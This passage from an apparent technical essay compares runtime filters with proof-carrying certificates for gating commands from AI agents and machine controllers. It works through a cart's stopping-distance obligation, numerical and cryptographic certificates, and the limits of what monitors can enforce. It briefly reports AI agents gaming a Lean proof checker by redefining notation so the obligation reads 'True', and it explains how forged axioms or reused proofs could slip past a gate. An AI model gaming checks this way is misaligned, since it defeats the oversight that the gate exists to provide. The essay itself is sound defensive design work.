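For the cart, requiring a proof is mostly a disadvantage, because the device may refuse a safe command whose proof is missing or late. A filter doesn't need a proof or any cooperation from the controller. It can check whether a command is safe with a few multiplications and one comparison. Checking a certificate would take longer than that calculation, and a general proof checker is a much larger program to trust than the formula. Where a device can decide its safety property exactly and quickly, a filter is the better design.

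Ciliberto and colleagues make the best-developed case for proofs over filters. Their software gate requires a proof for each of an AI agent's operations. They compare it with policy engines, which are runtime filters that apply fixed rules to decide which operations may run. In their example, an agent has 2,000 euros for a three-night trip, and a rule caps each night at 600 euros. The rule is safe because three nights can cost at most 1,800 euros, but it rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total only 1,900. An agent that must instead prove that each booking respects the budget can take the 900-euro room.

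The example shows only that a crude rule refuses good actions. A simple filter that keeps a running total would accept the same bookings. Ciliberto and colleagues recognize that a policy engine can enforce the exact rule if someone has derived it and a program can decide it. With their gate, the policy author doesn't have to invent a cap or prove that it is safe.

Their general result applies beyond hotel prices. They call a gate safe if it admits only operations that keep the agreement in every situation the agent can't rule out. They prove that a gate demanding exactly this condition admits every operation that any other safe gate admits. For some agreements the condition is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. Every safe policy engine must then reject some safe operation. A proof gate can still admit that operation if someone finds a proof, because the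 gate only has to check it.

They also show that a proof gate can allow everything a good filter allows. If someone has proved a filter's rule safe, the agent can apply the rule to its own request and attach the general proof along with the result. The cart's controller could do this with the formula for stopping distance. The gate would have more to check than the filter, but it could also accept commands proved safe in other ways.

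"Most permissive" describes what a gate could admit if the agent found every proof that exists, which real agents won't do. Ciliberto and colleagues note that proofs may be hard to find before they expire, and they call for tests that count rejected and expired requests as well as violations, so that a gate can't score well by refusing everything. Without such measurements, the gate's practical advantage over a carefully designed policy engine remains a conjecture.

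Undecidability matters less for machines, because a computer can settle any safety property of a finite description if it has enough time. A device with a tenth of a second to act doesn't, so proofs are useful when deciding whether a command is safe is slow but checking a proof of its safety is fast.

A drone flying between warehouse shelves is one such case. Suppose a command counts as safe if some sequence of maneuvers can then bring the drone to a hover without touching anything. With 5 maneuvers to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are 5²⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion. The drone's safety computer can't try them all. A better search method would skip most of them but might still miss the deadline. Checking one given sequence takes only 20 steps of simulation, so the controller can send the sequence with its command as the certificate. If the simulation shows a collision, the drone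 ignores the command.

A filter could test only a few fixed maneuvers, such as braking in a straight line, but it would then refuse any command that leaves a turn as the only way to stay safe. The 600-euro cap has the same problem, but in the warehouse no simple running total solves it.

The example also shows that a small change can turn a filter into a certificate checker. If the warehouse filter accepts a suggested maneuver from the controller and simulates it, it has become a certificate checker, even though the suggestion isn't a formal proof. Certified Control, the research design for self-driving cars, divides the work the same way, with the controller supplying sensor evidence and the checker verifying it.

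Proofs also have an advantage in machines whose tasks change. A shield or a barrier function is built for one machine and one kind of task, so a new task may require a new analysis. A proof checker stays the same when the specification changes, because the controller must supply the new reasoning. This advantage could be large for a general-purpose robot, though it is small for a machine with one job, such as a cart on a rail.

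### Audit records that carry the name of proof

The word "proof" is also used for systems that don't check proofs. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes attaching a certificate to every important action of an AI agent, such as publishing data outside a company. The certificate contains a standard description of the action, receipts from the software that ran it, records of human approval, material for replaying the decision, and references that help show whether anyone has altered the record. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that such evidence supports accountability but differs from a checked derivation about an action's possible outcomes.

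Wang's system can stop an action when it controls the software that executes it. In its "observe only" mode, the evidence arrives after the action, so it can help a company find out who approved a mistake but comes too late to stop a motor. Wang is open about this delay and wants every certificate to state how far its approval could be enforced.

Wang's test results show that evidence and decision have separate roles in the system. On a benchmark of 96 recorded cases, removing the component that protects the records' integrity made the "proofs" unstable, but the system still routed the actions as before. In a proof gate, breaking the proofs would have stopped the actions.

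A buyer can tell the designs apart by asking how each handles a dangerous command from a controller that holds all the required keys. The answers for the cart at 9.3 meters follow.

| Gate | What acceptance establishes | Work for the device | What has to be right | Command to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (MAVLink 2, SecOC, DNP3) | A keyholder sent this command recently, and nobody altered it | Compute one short code | The keys, and every system that holds them | Passes |
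| Proof of permission (Grey) | The sender has the right to give this command | Check a short chain of signed statements | The keys, the access policy and the proof checker | Passes |
| Runtime filter (shield, control barrier function) | The command is safe according to the device's model | Look up or calculate the answer | The specification, the model, the sensors and the decision method | Blocked, or replaced by braking |
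| Safety certificate | The sender has shown that the command is safe according to the model | Check the argument supplied | The specification, the model, the sensors and the checker | Blocked, because no valid certificate exists |

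## What a certificate must establish about a command

The controller can prove that accelerating is safe when the cart is 9.2 meters along its rail, but not at 9.3 meters, because accelerating there is unsafe. The last position from which the command is safe is somewhere between the two. A device that sets this limit too far along the rail will crash, and one that sets it too early will refuse harmless commands. Finding the limit for the cart takes only school physics.

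### The cart's inequality

Let *x* be the cart's position in meters, *v* its speed, and *u* the acceleration that the controller requests for the next 0.1 seconds. By the end of that time the cart has moved 0.1*v* + 0.005*u* meters and its speed is *v* + 0.1*u*. It then needs (*v* + 0.1*u*)²/8 meters to stop. The obligation is therefore

*x* + 0.1*v* + 0.005*u* + (*v* + 0.1*u*)²/8 ≤ 10,

if a stop exactly at the wall counts as a stop in time. For the command from the previous section, 1 m/s² at a speed of 2 m/s, the distance covered and the stopping distance add up to 0.205 + 0.551 = 0.756 meters, so the command is safe only if it starts at or before 9.244 meters.

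Each certificate must show that the cart can still stop before the wall after the command's 0.1 seconds. Proving only that the cart doesn't touch the wall during those 0.1 seconds is not enough. With the cart at 9.7 meters, a controller could prove that much, since the cart would only reach 9.905 meters. But the cart would then be moving at 2.1 m/s with less than 0.1 meters left, and no later command could stop it in time.

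The inequality covers only the end of the step, which is enough here because, while the cart moves forward, its position plus its stopping distance never decreases, even under full braking. So if the sum is at most 10 at the end of the step, it was at most 10 throughout.

A real command also starts slightly after the sensors take their reading. If the cart continues at 2 m/s for 0.05 seconds before the command starts, it covers another 0.1 meters, and the limit drops to 9.144 meters. If the motor is still accelerating the cart at 1 m/s² during the delay, the limit drops to 9.111 meters. The obligation therefore depends on the maximum delay and on what the machine does during it.

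### The general definition

Ciliberto and colleagues designed their gate for AI agents that use software tools, but they define the obligation for any machine or service. Their definition has four parts.

The state describes everything relevant to safety, which for the cart is its position and speed. The constraint is the condition every state must satisfy. For the cart it is *x* + *v*²/8 ≤ 10, which means the cart can still stop.

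The transition model lists, for each command and starting state, every state that might occur while the command runs. It may include states that never occur in practice, but it must not leave out any that can. Suppose tests show that the motor delivers up to 1.1 m/s² when the controller requests 1, and that worn brakes may manage only 3.8 m/s². A model that allows for both moves the last safe starting point from 9.244 to 9.209 meters. The owner gives up 3.5 centimeters of rail for a proof that still applies when the hardware performs slightly worse than its data sheet. (The examples below go back to the exact figures.)

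The view is the part of the state that the device shows the controller. In the paper's travel example, the agent can send a passport to the consulate but never sees its contents. A cart might report its position only to the nearest 0.1 meters. A report of 9.2 covers every position from 9.15 to 9.25. Accelerating from 9.25 is unsafe, so the controller can't prove that command safe, even if the cart is really at 9.16. It could still prove that holding the speed at 2 m/s is safe, because that would be safe even from 9.25.

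With *i* for the command, *o* for the view, C for the constraint and D for the transition model, the obligation reads:

for every state *s* with View(*s*) = *o* and C(*s*), there is some *s*′ with D(*i*, *s*, *s*′), and every such *s*′ satisfies C(*s*′).

The condition C(*s*) lets the controller assume that the machine satisfies the constraint now. This can matter a great deal. Suppose the cart reports 9.5 meters at 2 m/s, which covers positions up to 9.55. From 9.55 even full braking would end in the wall, so without the assumption the controller couldn't prove that braking is safe. But if every earlier step has preserved the constraint, the cart can't be beyond 9.5, and from there full braking works. (Errors in the sensor readings themselves are a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

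### Commands that the model doesn't cover

The words "there is some *s*′" require the transition model to list at least one resulting state for the command. Suppose the cart's model covers accelerations from −4 to 3 m/s², and the controller requests 30 m/s². The model lists no resulting states for this command, so the claim "every resulting state is safe" is true only because there are no states to check. Without the extra condition, the controller could prove a command safe because nobody had described its effects.

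Ciliberto and colleagues call the extra condition enabledness. The device must refuse any command for which the model has no resulting state, even if the motor could carry it out.

Leaving states out of a tool's model can also express rules about permission. In the travel-agent example, the agent may collect its 300-euro fee only when the trip is complete, so the payment tool's model leaves out all other states. To get paid, the agent has to prove that the trip is complete. The owner of an industrial oven could likewise leave every state with an open door out of the model for "heat". The controller would then have to prove that the door is closed, and no separate interlock rule would be necessary.

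Enabledness doesn't show that a command will ever finish. A model can describe the states of an operation that runs forever.

### Late proofs and repeated commands

Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the cart keeps moving meanwhile. The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues therefore keeps running its own control step between the agent's commands. After each step, the Airlock publishes a numbered view. A request specifies the command, the view the proof relies on, and an allowance *n*. The proof must show that the command is safe from every state the machine could reach within *n* control steps of that view. Ciliberto and colleagues call this the delayed obligation. A later section covers what the control step should do when no proof arrives.

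Suppose each of the cart's control steps holds its speed at 2 m/s for 0.05 seconds. Every step in the allowance then costs 0.1 meters of rail, so the command to accelerate is provable only if the view shows a position at or before

9.244 − 0.1*n* meters.

With *n* = 1, this is the earlier limit of 9.144 meters. With *n* = 4, the controller has 0.2 seconds to deliver a proof and have it accepted, but the limit falls to 8.844 meters. A slow prover therefore needs a wider margin. The Airlock checks proofs in parallel with its control steps, so it continues to control the machine while checking a long proof.

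Their definition is slightly stricter than necessary because it also counts states in the middle of a control step as possible starting points, although a command can start only between steps.

Repeating a command is dangerous even when its proof is correct and recent. Suppose the controller proves that accelerating from 9.2 meters is safe, and the cart accelerates to 2.1 m/s, reaching 9.405 meters. If the device accepted the same proof again, the cart would reach 9.62 meters at 2.2 m/s. It would then need 0.605 meters to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s even with full braking. The Airlock therefore discards each accepted proof as soon as its command has run.

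This rule isn't enough by itself, because the controller could send two different commands whose proofs both rely on the view at 9.2 meters. So the Airlock also rejects any proof that relies on a view older than the agent's last command. The Grey doors needed an outside party to count how often someone had used a permission, but a proof-gated cart can do this alone because it publishes the views and carries out the commands.

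Changing the command after the check would be just as harmful. When a new request arrives, the Airlock cancels the old request's check and clears its result, so approval for a gentle command can't carry over to a violent one.

### Why the device writes the statement

The device, not the controller, forms the obligation, and it takes the cart's position from its own record. An attacker can still change what the obligation means without changing its text, because proof languages such as Lean let users define new notation. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a macro, a rule for rewriting text, that replaces the obligation with "True". The proof of "True" is trivial and correct but has no bearing on the cart. They cite a case in which AI agents exploited notation this way in a system that accepts Lean proofs. They propose that the device build the statement directly in the proof checker's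 internal language, where the sender's notation has no effect.

Software for this kind of comparison already exists. The *SafeVerify* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a script that checks whether a submitted Lean file matches a given specification. The script guards against files that alter the checking environment or add their own axioms. For example, a controller that added the axiom "the cart is at 0 meters" could prove almost any command safe. A device therefore needs a fixed list of permitted axioms as well as a fixed statement.

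### The theorem and its four assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraint holds at every instant from the start of a contract until it closes, including while commands are running. The result holds for any sequence of requests and proofs that the agent sends. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The proof checker accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the permitted axioms.
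2. The transition models include every state that can actually occur during a command or a control step.
3. The device's own control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies the constraint, and never breaks the constraint afterwards.
4. The device follows its procedure. It runs one operation at a time with no gaps, reads the state after each one, and runs a command only once, within its allowance, after checking the proof for exactly that command.

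The argument proceeds one operation at a time. By the third assumption, the contract starts in a safe state and control steps keep the state safe. If an operation is a command, the device has checked a proof (fourth assumption), so the obligation is true (first), and it covers the states that actually occur (second). After either a control step or a command, the next operation therefore also starts from a safe state.

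The constraint has to include the stopping distance because of the third assumption. If it required only that the cart not touch the wall, the control step would have to keep the cart safe even when it is 9.95 meters along the rail and moving at 2 m/s, and no braking could stop it before the wall.

None of the assumptions requires the agent to be competent or honest, though the second requires that the agent have no other way to move the machine. The theorem concerns the state as the device describes it, so to conclude that the world is safe, Ciliberto and colleagues add two more assumptions, that the description remains true of the world and that every world that fits a permitted description is safe. For example, a record that puts the cart at 9.2 meters can be accurate while the world is still unsafe, because someone has parked a trolley at 9.5 meters.

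Ciliberto and colleagues have formalized the framework in Lean 4. Their public repository contains the definitions and machine-checked proofs, matches them to the results in the paper and states the assumptions, so a reader doesn't have to trust their algebra. They don't measure how long agents take to find proofs or how long gates take to check them, and leave that to a later evaluation.

### When the tool is a motor

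Much of the reasoning carries over from software tools to a motor unchanged, but some of the assumptions become harder to satisfy.

Unlike the Airlock's record of payment instructions, which stays the same between payments, a moving cart's position changes between commands. Ciliberto and colleagues reason that the gaps between operations last microseconds, during which a cart moving at 2 meters per second travels a few thousandths of a millimeter. But if the device's computer pauses for 50 milliseconds, the cart travels 0.1 meters. The researchers propose setting a maximum gap and adding the changes that could happen during it to every transition model. This works only if the device can guarantee that no gap exceeds the maximum, which an ordinary desktop operating system generally can't.

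For the same reason, an allowance counted in control steps means little for a motor unless each step has a maximum duration.

The paper's closest example to a moving machine is an agent that rents computers by the hour. Stopping the jobs takes time, and the bill keeps growing until they stop. The constraint is therefore

bill so far + charging rate × time needed to shut down ≤ budget.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost 120 euros an hour, and a shutdown takes up to 15 minutes. The shutdown can then cost up to 30 euros, so the bill may not exceed 970 euros while the jobs are running. This reserve corresponds to the cart's stopping distance.

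The evidence for the transition model also differs between payments and brakes. A payment provider can promise never to charge more than the limit on a payment instruction, and to compensate the customer if it does. For brakes, someone has to measure how well they work when they are hot, wet or worn, and the model's accuracy depends on those tests.

Finally, the Airlock waits for each operation to finish before it runs another control step. This is reasonable for a hotel booking, but after a command such as "drive to the far end", the device would run no control steps until the cart arrived. The examples here avoid this problem because each command lasts only 0.1 seconds, and certifying longer motions raises further questions.

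### Logical proofs

The definition specifies what must be proved but leaves open what kind of evidence the controller sends. Tegmark and Omohundro would let secure hardware accept cryptographic proofs as well as ordinary formal ones. For simple inequalities, a few numbers can be enough evidence.

A logical proof is the most general form of certificate. In Lean, a statement is a type, like the type "whole number" in a programming language, and a proof is an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel checks whether the expression has that type. For a cart at a known position, the proof is plain arithmetic, and Lean's existing automation can usually produce it without an AI prover.

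The device has to trust the kernel, the definitions and the permitted axioms. It can reduce its reliance on any one kernel by running several. Lean (2026) lists a reference kernel in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself, and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that if the device requires every kernel to accept, only one of them needs to be sound. This requirement takes more checking time and lets a faulty kernel block a valid proof.

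A proof checker can be as small as the one for Metamath, which has 300 lines. Necula and Lee's kernel took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check the proof for each packet filter, which would be fast enough for the cart. But those filters were short programs without loops, so their checking times are a poor guide to how long it would take to check a proof about a walking robot.

### Numerical witnesses

For some obligations the controller can send a short list of numbers instead of a proof. The best-known case is linear inequalities, in which unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added together. Around 1900 the mathematician Gyula Farkas showed that if some linear inequalities can all hold at once and together imply another, that one can always be derived by multiplying each of the given inequalities by a suitable non-negative number and adding the results. The controller sends these numbers,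 called Farkas multipliers.

Suppose the device knows that the cart is at or before 9.14 meters, and that the command will start within 0.05 seconds, during which the cart rolls on at 2 m/s. With *d* for the delay, accelerating is safe if *x* + 2*d* ≤ 9.24375, which is the limit of 9.244 meters before rounding. The controller sends the multipliers 1 and 2, and the device computes:

1 × (*x* ≤ 9.14) + 2 × (*d* ≤ 0.05) gives *x* + 2*d* ≤ 9.24,

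and 9.24 ≤ 9.24375, so the command is safe.

Anyone could find these multipliers by eye, but a robot arm might have 500 inequalities in 50 unknowns, and finding its multipliers would mean solving an optimization problem. Checking them takes about 25,000 multiplications, or 2.5 milliseconds on a chip that does 10 million a second. At 4 bytes per multiplier, the certificate takes up 2 kilobytes.

The check depends on the device's arithmetic and on the translation of the obligation into inequalities. Multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality, so the device must reject negative multipliers, or the controller could derive false inequalities. The device should also calculate with whole numbers or exact fractions, since a rounding error could make a false inequality appear true.

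Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the method doesn't apply directly when the speed is uncertain. The device can replace the square with a linear upper bound. For speeds between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, *v*² is never more than 4*v* − 3.99. This bound overestimates *v*² by at most 0.01, which adds at most 1.25 millimeters to the stopping distance. For a machine that needs a new certificate ten times a second, this seems the most practical form. A logical proof, checked once at the factory, can establish that any command passing the linear test also meets the real obligation, and the controller then sends only numbers.

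### Succinct cryptographic proofs

The third form is useful when the full argument is too long for the device to read, or when the sender wants to keep part of it secret. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* describes how to turn a statement into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "*a* = *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of nonnegative numbers is 0 only if every one of them is 0, and "or" becomes multiplication. A check that a number lies within a limit gives 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.

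In whole millimeters, the cart's obligation for accelerating at 2 m/s is "end = start + 205 and end ≤ 9,448". From 9,200 the end is 9,405, and the result is (9,405 − 9,200 − 205)² + 0 = 0. From 9,300 the true end is 9,505, which is over the limit, so the result is 0 + 1 = 1. If the controller supplies a false end of 9,440 instead, it is within the limit, but the result is (9,440 − 9,300 − 205)² + 0 = 4,225. No choice of end gives 0 when the cart starts from 9,300.

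For a long argument, the prover combines many such conditions into polynomials and convinces the device that these polynomials are 0 wherever they should be, without sending them in full. One common method works because two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the device compares them at one point chosen at random from 2²⁵⁰, the chance of missing a difference is less than 1 in 10⁷². The prover must commit to its polynomials cryptographically before it learns the point.

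The resulting proofs can be very small. In a scheme that the cryptographer Jens Groth published in 2016, a proof consists of three points on elliptic curves and takes up less than 200 bytes, however long the argument. Producing a proof is much slower than checking it, and usually much slower than running the computation it certifies. This is a serious problem for a controller that has only a tenth of a second available. The 2026 proposal contains no measurements of its own method and lists how much computation proving requires among the open questions.

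The device also has more to trust. The certificate in that proposal names the policy, the version of the compiler that translated it, the action, the public data, the approved verification key and the system's parameters, and ends with the proof. If the compiler mistranslates the obligation, the device will check the wrong statement. In Groth's scheme, anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate the parameters could forge proofs. Formal methods can reduce how much the device must trust. Reservoir's *Cairo Verification* contains a Lean proof that one such translation is correct, for programs in Cairo, a language designed for succinct proofs.

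Succinct proofs also weaken the claim that no intelligence, however great, can prove a falsehood. False statements can have proofs that pass verification in these systems, and the device is safe only because finding one would take an impractical amount of computation. It is reasonable to assume that no known attacker could do this. A factory could use a succinct proof to show that a secret cutting program stays within a machine tool's limits, and it would have hours to prepare the proof before the first cut.

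## Which safety properties a device can check on its own

The cart's specification covers only one wall. People want much more from other machines. A hospital wants its surgical robot to help patients, and a town may want to be sure that the local machine shop never makes gun parts. No certificate can guarantee all of this, because refusing commands can't bring about some of these outcomes, and others depend on facts the device never receives.

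### "Never" and "eventually"

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider gave liveness a formal definition in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states; if the system stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of runs that meet a requirement.

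A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The cart never touches the wall" is a safety property because nothing the cart does after touching the wall can undo the contact. Safety in this technical sense has little to do with danger, so "the printer never prints in blue" is also a safety property.

A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that meets the requirement. "The cart eventually reaches the loading bay" is a liveness property, because a cart that has stood still for a year could still get there. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the cart must reach the loading bay within 60 seconds and doesn't, no continuation can meet the requirement.

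Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines one safety property with one liveness property. The safety part contains every run that, at each moment, could still have gone on to satisfy the original property. The liveness part excludes only the runs that could always have gone on to satisfy it but never did. For "the cart reaches the loading bay without touching the wall", the safety part is that the cart never touches the wall, and the remaining requirement is that it reaches the bay. A designer can split any requirement this way and look for a gate that enforces the safety part.

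### What refusing can enforce

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it does is follow a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one.

A device can't check some properties on its own, partly because its monitor sees only the actual run. Suppose a guard robot's patrol must not reveal whether the safe is full. A single patrol can't break this rule by itself, because a violation depends on whether the robot would have taken a different route if the safe had been empty.

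The monitor also has no information about what the program will do next. If a rule requires a gas valve to be closed whenever the machine stops, the monitor would have to keep the valve shut from the start, because the program might stop at any moment. It would have to do this even if the program would have closed the valve before stopping.

Within these limits, a monitor can enforce useful rules with very little memory. Schneider's example, a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, takes one bit. A kitchen robot could likewise use one bit to refuse to touch salad after handling raw chicken until it has washed its gripper.

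If a manufacturer and a regulator each put a monitor in front of the same motor, the motor obeys both sets of rules. A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that follows from it, though it refuses some runs that the looser rule would allow. The cart's gate relies on this when it requires that the cart can still stop, which is stricter than requiring that it not touch the wall. A rule that permits nothing enforces every safety property a monitor can enforce, but it makes the machine useless. A monitor can't make a controller do its job by refusing commands, because the controller can always stop sending them.

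There are also safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Schneider gave the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a certain number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because it can't stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built a more exact theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because a clock tick breaks that rule and the monitor can only observe clock ticks.

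A moving machine creates the same problem. Suppose the cart is 9.45 meters along its rail, moving at 2 m/s, and a faulty controller commands it to hold that speed instead of braking. After 0.1 seconds the cart would be at 9.65 meters and would need another 0.5 meters to stop, so it would hit the wall. No certificate exists for that command, so the gate rejects it. But rejecting the command doesn't slow the cart, which will reach the wall in less than 0.3 seconds if it keeps rolling at 2 m/s. A gate can enforce braking only if the device can apply the brakes itself, which goes beyond what Schneider's monitors do. Basin and colleagues mention later models of monitors that can insert actions as well as suppress them. A later section covers how to choose the action to insert.

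The proof in a certificate can draw on information about all of a program's possible runs, which these monitors lack. Schneider excluded theorem provers and proof-carrying code from his class because they use this information. With a proof of this kind, a device can enforce the rule about the gas valve. If the controller proves that its program closes the valve before every possible stop, and the device runs exactly that program, the device can let the valve open. The proof must also cover power cuts, perhaps by relying on a spring that closes the valve.

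### What the device has to know

Requirements about physical machines also differ in what information is needed to check them. The simplest can be checked from the command alone. Suppose a hydraulic press has a piston with an area of 0.002 square meters and may push with at most 6,000 newtons. Force is pressure times area, so a command for 3.5 million pascals would produce 7,000 newtons, and the device rejects it. The device can check this itself with one multiplication, so a certificate would add nothing.

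A device cannot check some simple limits from the command alone. A 900-watt heater warms a one-kilogram aluminum block by about 1 °C per second if no heat escapes. The command "heat for 60 seconds" would take the block from 120 to 180 °C, or from 150 to 210 °C. If the limit is 200 °C, the device must know the starting temperature to judge the command.

Other limits depend on history. Suppose a radiotherapy machine may give a patient at most 60 gray in total (the gray is the unit of absorbed dose). If its record shows 29 sessions of 2 gray, or 58 gray so far, it may give 2 more but not 3. A certificate can prove that the next dose stays within the limit as long as the record is right, so the device has to keep the record where the controller can't change it. The record will still be wrong if another hospital treated the same patient last year and nobody entered the dose. The gate also can't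 ensure that the patient receives all 60 gray, although too little radiation can be as dangerous as too much.

Requirements about the surroundings depend on sensors (covered in their own section) and on assumptions about how people move. Suppose a robot's hand moves at 1 m/s toward a person 0.8 meters away. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake evenly to a stop, so the hand travels 0.2 meters. A person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 meters in that time. The total is 0.68 meters, which is less than the gap, so a certificate can show that the hand will stop before the two meet. If the person runs at 3 m/s, the total is 1.1 meters and the proof fails.

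Even then, the person can walk into the stationary hand. The robot therefore can't guarantee "no contact" on its own, though it may be able to guarantee "no contact while the hand is moving." In *Toward the Design of Robotic Software with Verifiable Safety* (2009), Cheng, Rickert and colleagues considered someone who deliberately hits a robot that is moving out of the way as best it can. They proposed dividing responsibility in advance. The specification could assume, for example, that no object comes within 2 centimeters of the hand before the sensor has detected it. The robot would then be responsible for every collision except those in which an object violates this assumption.

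Requirements about how people use a product are much harder for a device to check. A customer who orders a short steel tube from a machine shop may build it into a pump or into a pistol. The commands, the metal and the finished tube are the same either way. An accurate transition model that covered later use would have to include the pistol, so no certificate could exist, and the machine would refuse the pump maker too. A device can compare a shape with known firearm parts, but that enforces a rule about shapes, not about use. The alternative is to require a signature from someone who has judged the customer, as Omohundro suggested for DNA synthesizers.

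Finally, some requirements concern several devices at once. Two 2,000-watt heaters share a circuit that can carry 3,000 watts. Each can truthfully certify that it draws less than the limit, and together they overload the circuit. If the owner allots each heater 1,500 watts, either one can check its own share without knowing about the other. The price is that a heater can't run at full power even when the other is off. (A later section looks at combined effects that are harder to divide up.)

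### A cut and a parcel

Helping the patient is a much harder requirement than any of these. Suppose a surgeon's assistant program commands a robot to cut 20 millimeters deep at a marked point. In one patient, the cut drains an abscess. In another, an artery lies 15 millimeters below that point, and the cut could be fatal. Given an accurate scan, a certificate could distinguish the two cases by proving that the blade stays at least 5 millimeters from every artery.

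The scan doesn't establish whether the patient needs the cut. A perfectly placed incision still injures someone who had no abscess. Judging whether it was harmful or helpful requires comparing what happened to the patient with what would have happened otherwise. As with the guard robot's secret, a single run isn't enough to determine the answer. A proof could make the comparison if the model predicted the course of the illness with and without surgery, but nobody has a model of the human body that good. In practice, a surgeon makes the judgment and signs for it, and the robot checks the signature and the boundaries of the cut.

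A delivery drone carrying a sealed box can prove that the weight, route and landing place are permitted. If medicine and explosives would produce the same readings, it can't prove that the contents are harmless, because the proof would have to hold for both. A signed declaration from the sender would let a proof go through, but its conclusion would then depend on the sender's honesty. Even opening the box might not show whether the delivery is safe, since a bottle of sleeping pills is ordinary for most people but dangerous for someone who is suicidal.

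### Replacing a goal with a rule for each car

The best-known example of an unreachable goal turned into a rule that a machine can check comes from self-driving cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, describe a car surrounded by others on a highway. If the others close in, nothing it does can prevent a crash, and it can rule out this situation only by staying parked.

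The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model replaces the goal "never be in an accident" with "never cause one". It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. Drivers should not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. They should treat right of way as something others give, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum distance:

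*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*), or zero if this is negative.

*v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* is the speed of the front car. The rear car may take up to ρ seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

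Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for *a*, 4 for *b* and 8 for *B*. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the distance is

9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25 ≈ 69.9 meters,

or about 2.3 seconds of driving.

To prove this, suppose the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows and the rear car responds as late as it allows. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and the formula ensures it is positive at both.

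When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must start braking at *b* or harder within ρ seconds and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Hasuo describes an RSS rule as a condition that a car can check now, paired with a response that is safe whenever the condition holds. The cart's constraint has the same form, with full braking as the response. Checking the distance takes only a few multiplications, so a runtime filter could do it without a certificate.

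A car applies the rule to each neighbor separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. It doesn't need to know the neighbors' plans or agree on anything with them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if every car on a multi-lane road follows the rules, no two cars collide. As with the heaters' shares of the circuit, the group stays safe when each member checks its own rule.

### What the rule leaves out

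The guarantee depends on other drivers. Suppose the front car in the example can actually brake at 10 m/s². If the rear car follows at 69.9 meters and does no more than the rule requires, it can hit the front car at about 34 km/h. A larger *B* would prevent this but make the car drive more timidly. If *B* is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the minimum distance rises to 126 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

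*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios, treats RSS distances as intentionally conservative. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites critics who find the RSS assumptions about other road users too simple for mixed traffic. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the formula also assumes the car has detected the vehicle ahead.

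*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers some evidence on how much the choice of model matters. Its method stages collisions in simulated traffic and tests whether a reference driver would have avoided them. A driver following RSS would have avoided 97.1% of the collisions in the main test. The method aims to produce avoidable collisions, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary roads. In one illustrated case, however, the RSS driver still crashes, while two other driver models avoid the collision.

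The word "cause" weakens the guarantee most. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states the central theorem as a promise that whoever follows the policy won't be held responsible for an accident. That doesn't protect a passenger whose car is hit through someone else's fault. Blame can also go to the wrong driver. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that RSS assigns responsibility badly when a car departs from the prescribed response and other road users benefit. A car can also do harm without colliding with anything, for example by parking across the exit of a fire station and blocking the engines, while still satisfying the distance formula.

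Manufacturers also benefit from the narrower guarantee. Hasuo observes that unclear liability is a heavy burden on companies that want to sell self-driving cars, and that RSS would define the limits of their responsibility. That is a legitimate use, but I think it strengthens the case for having regulators set the parameters.

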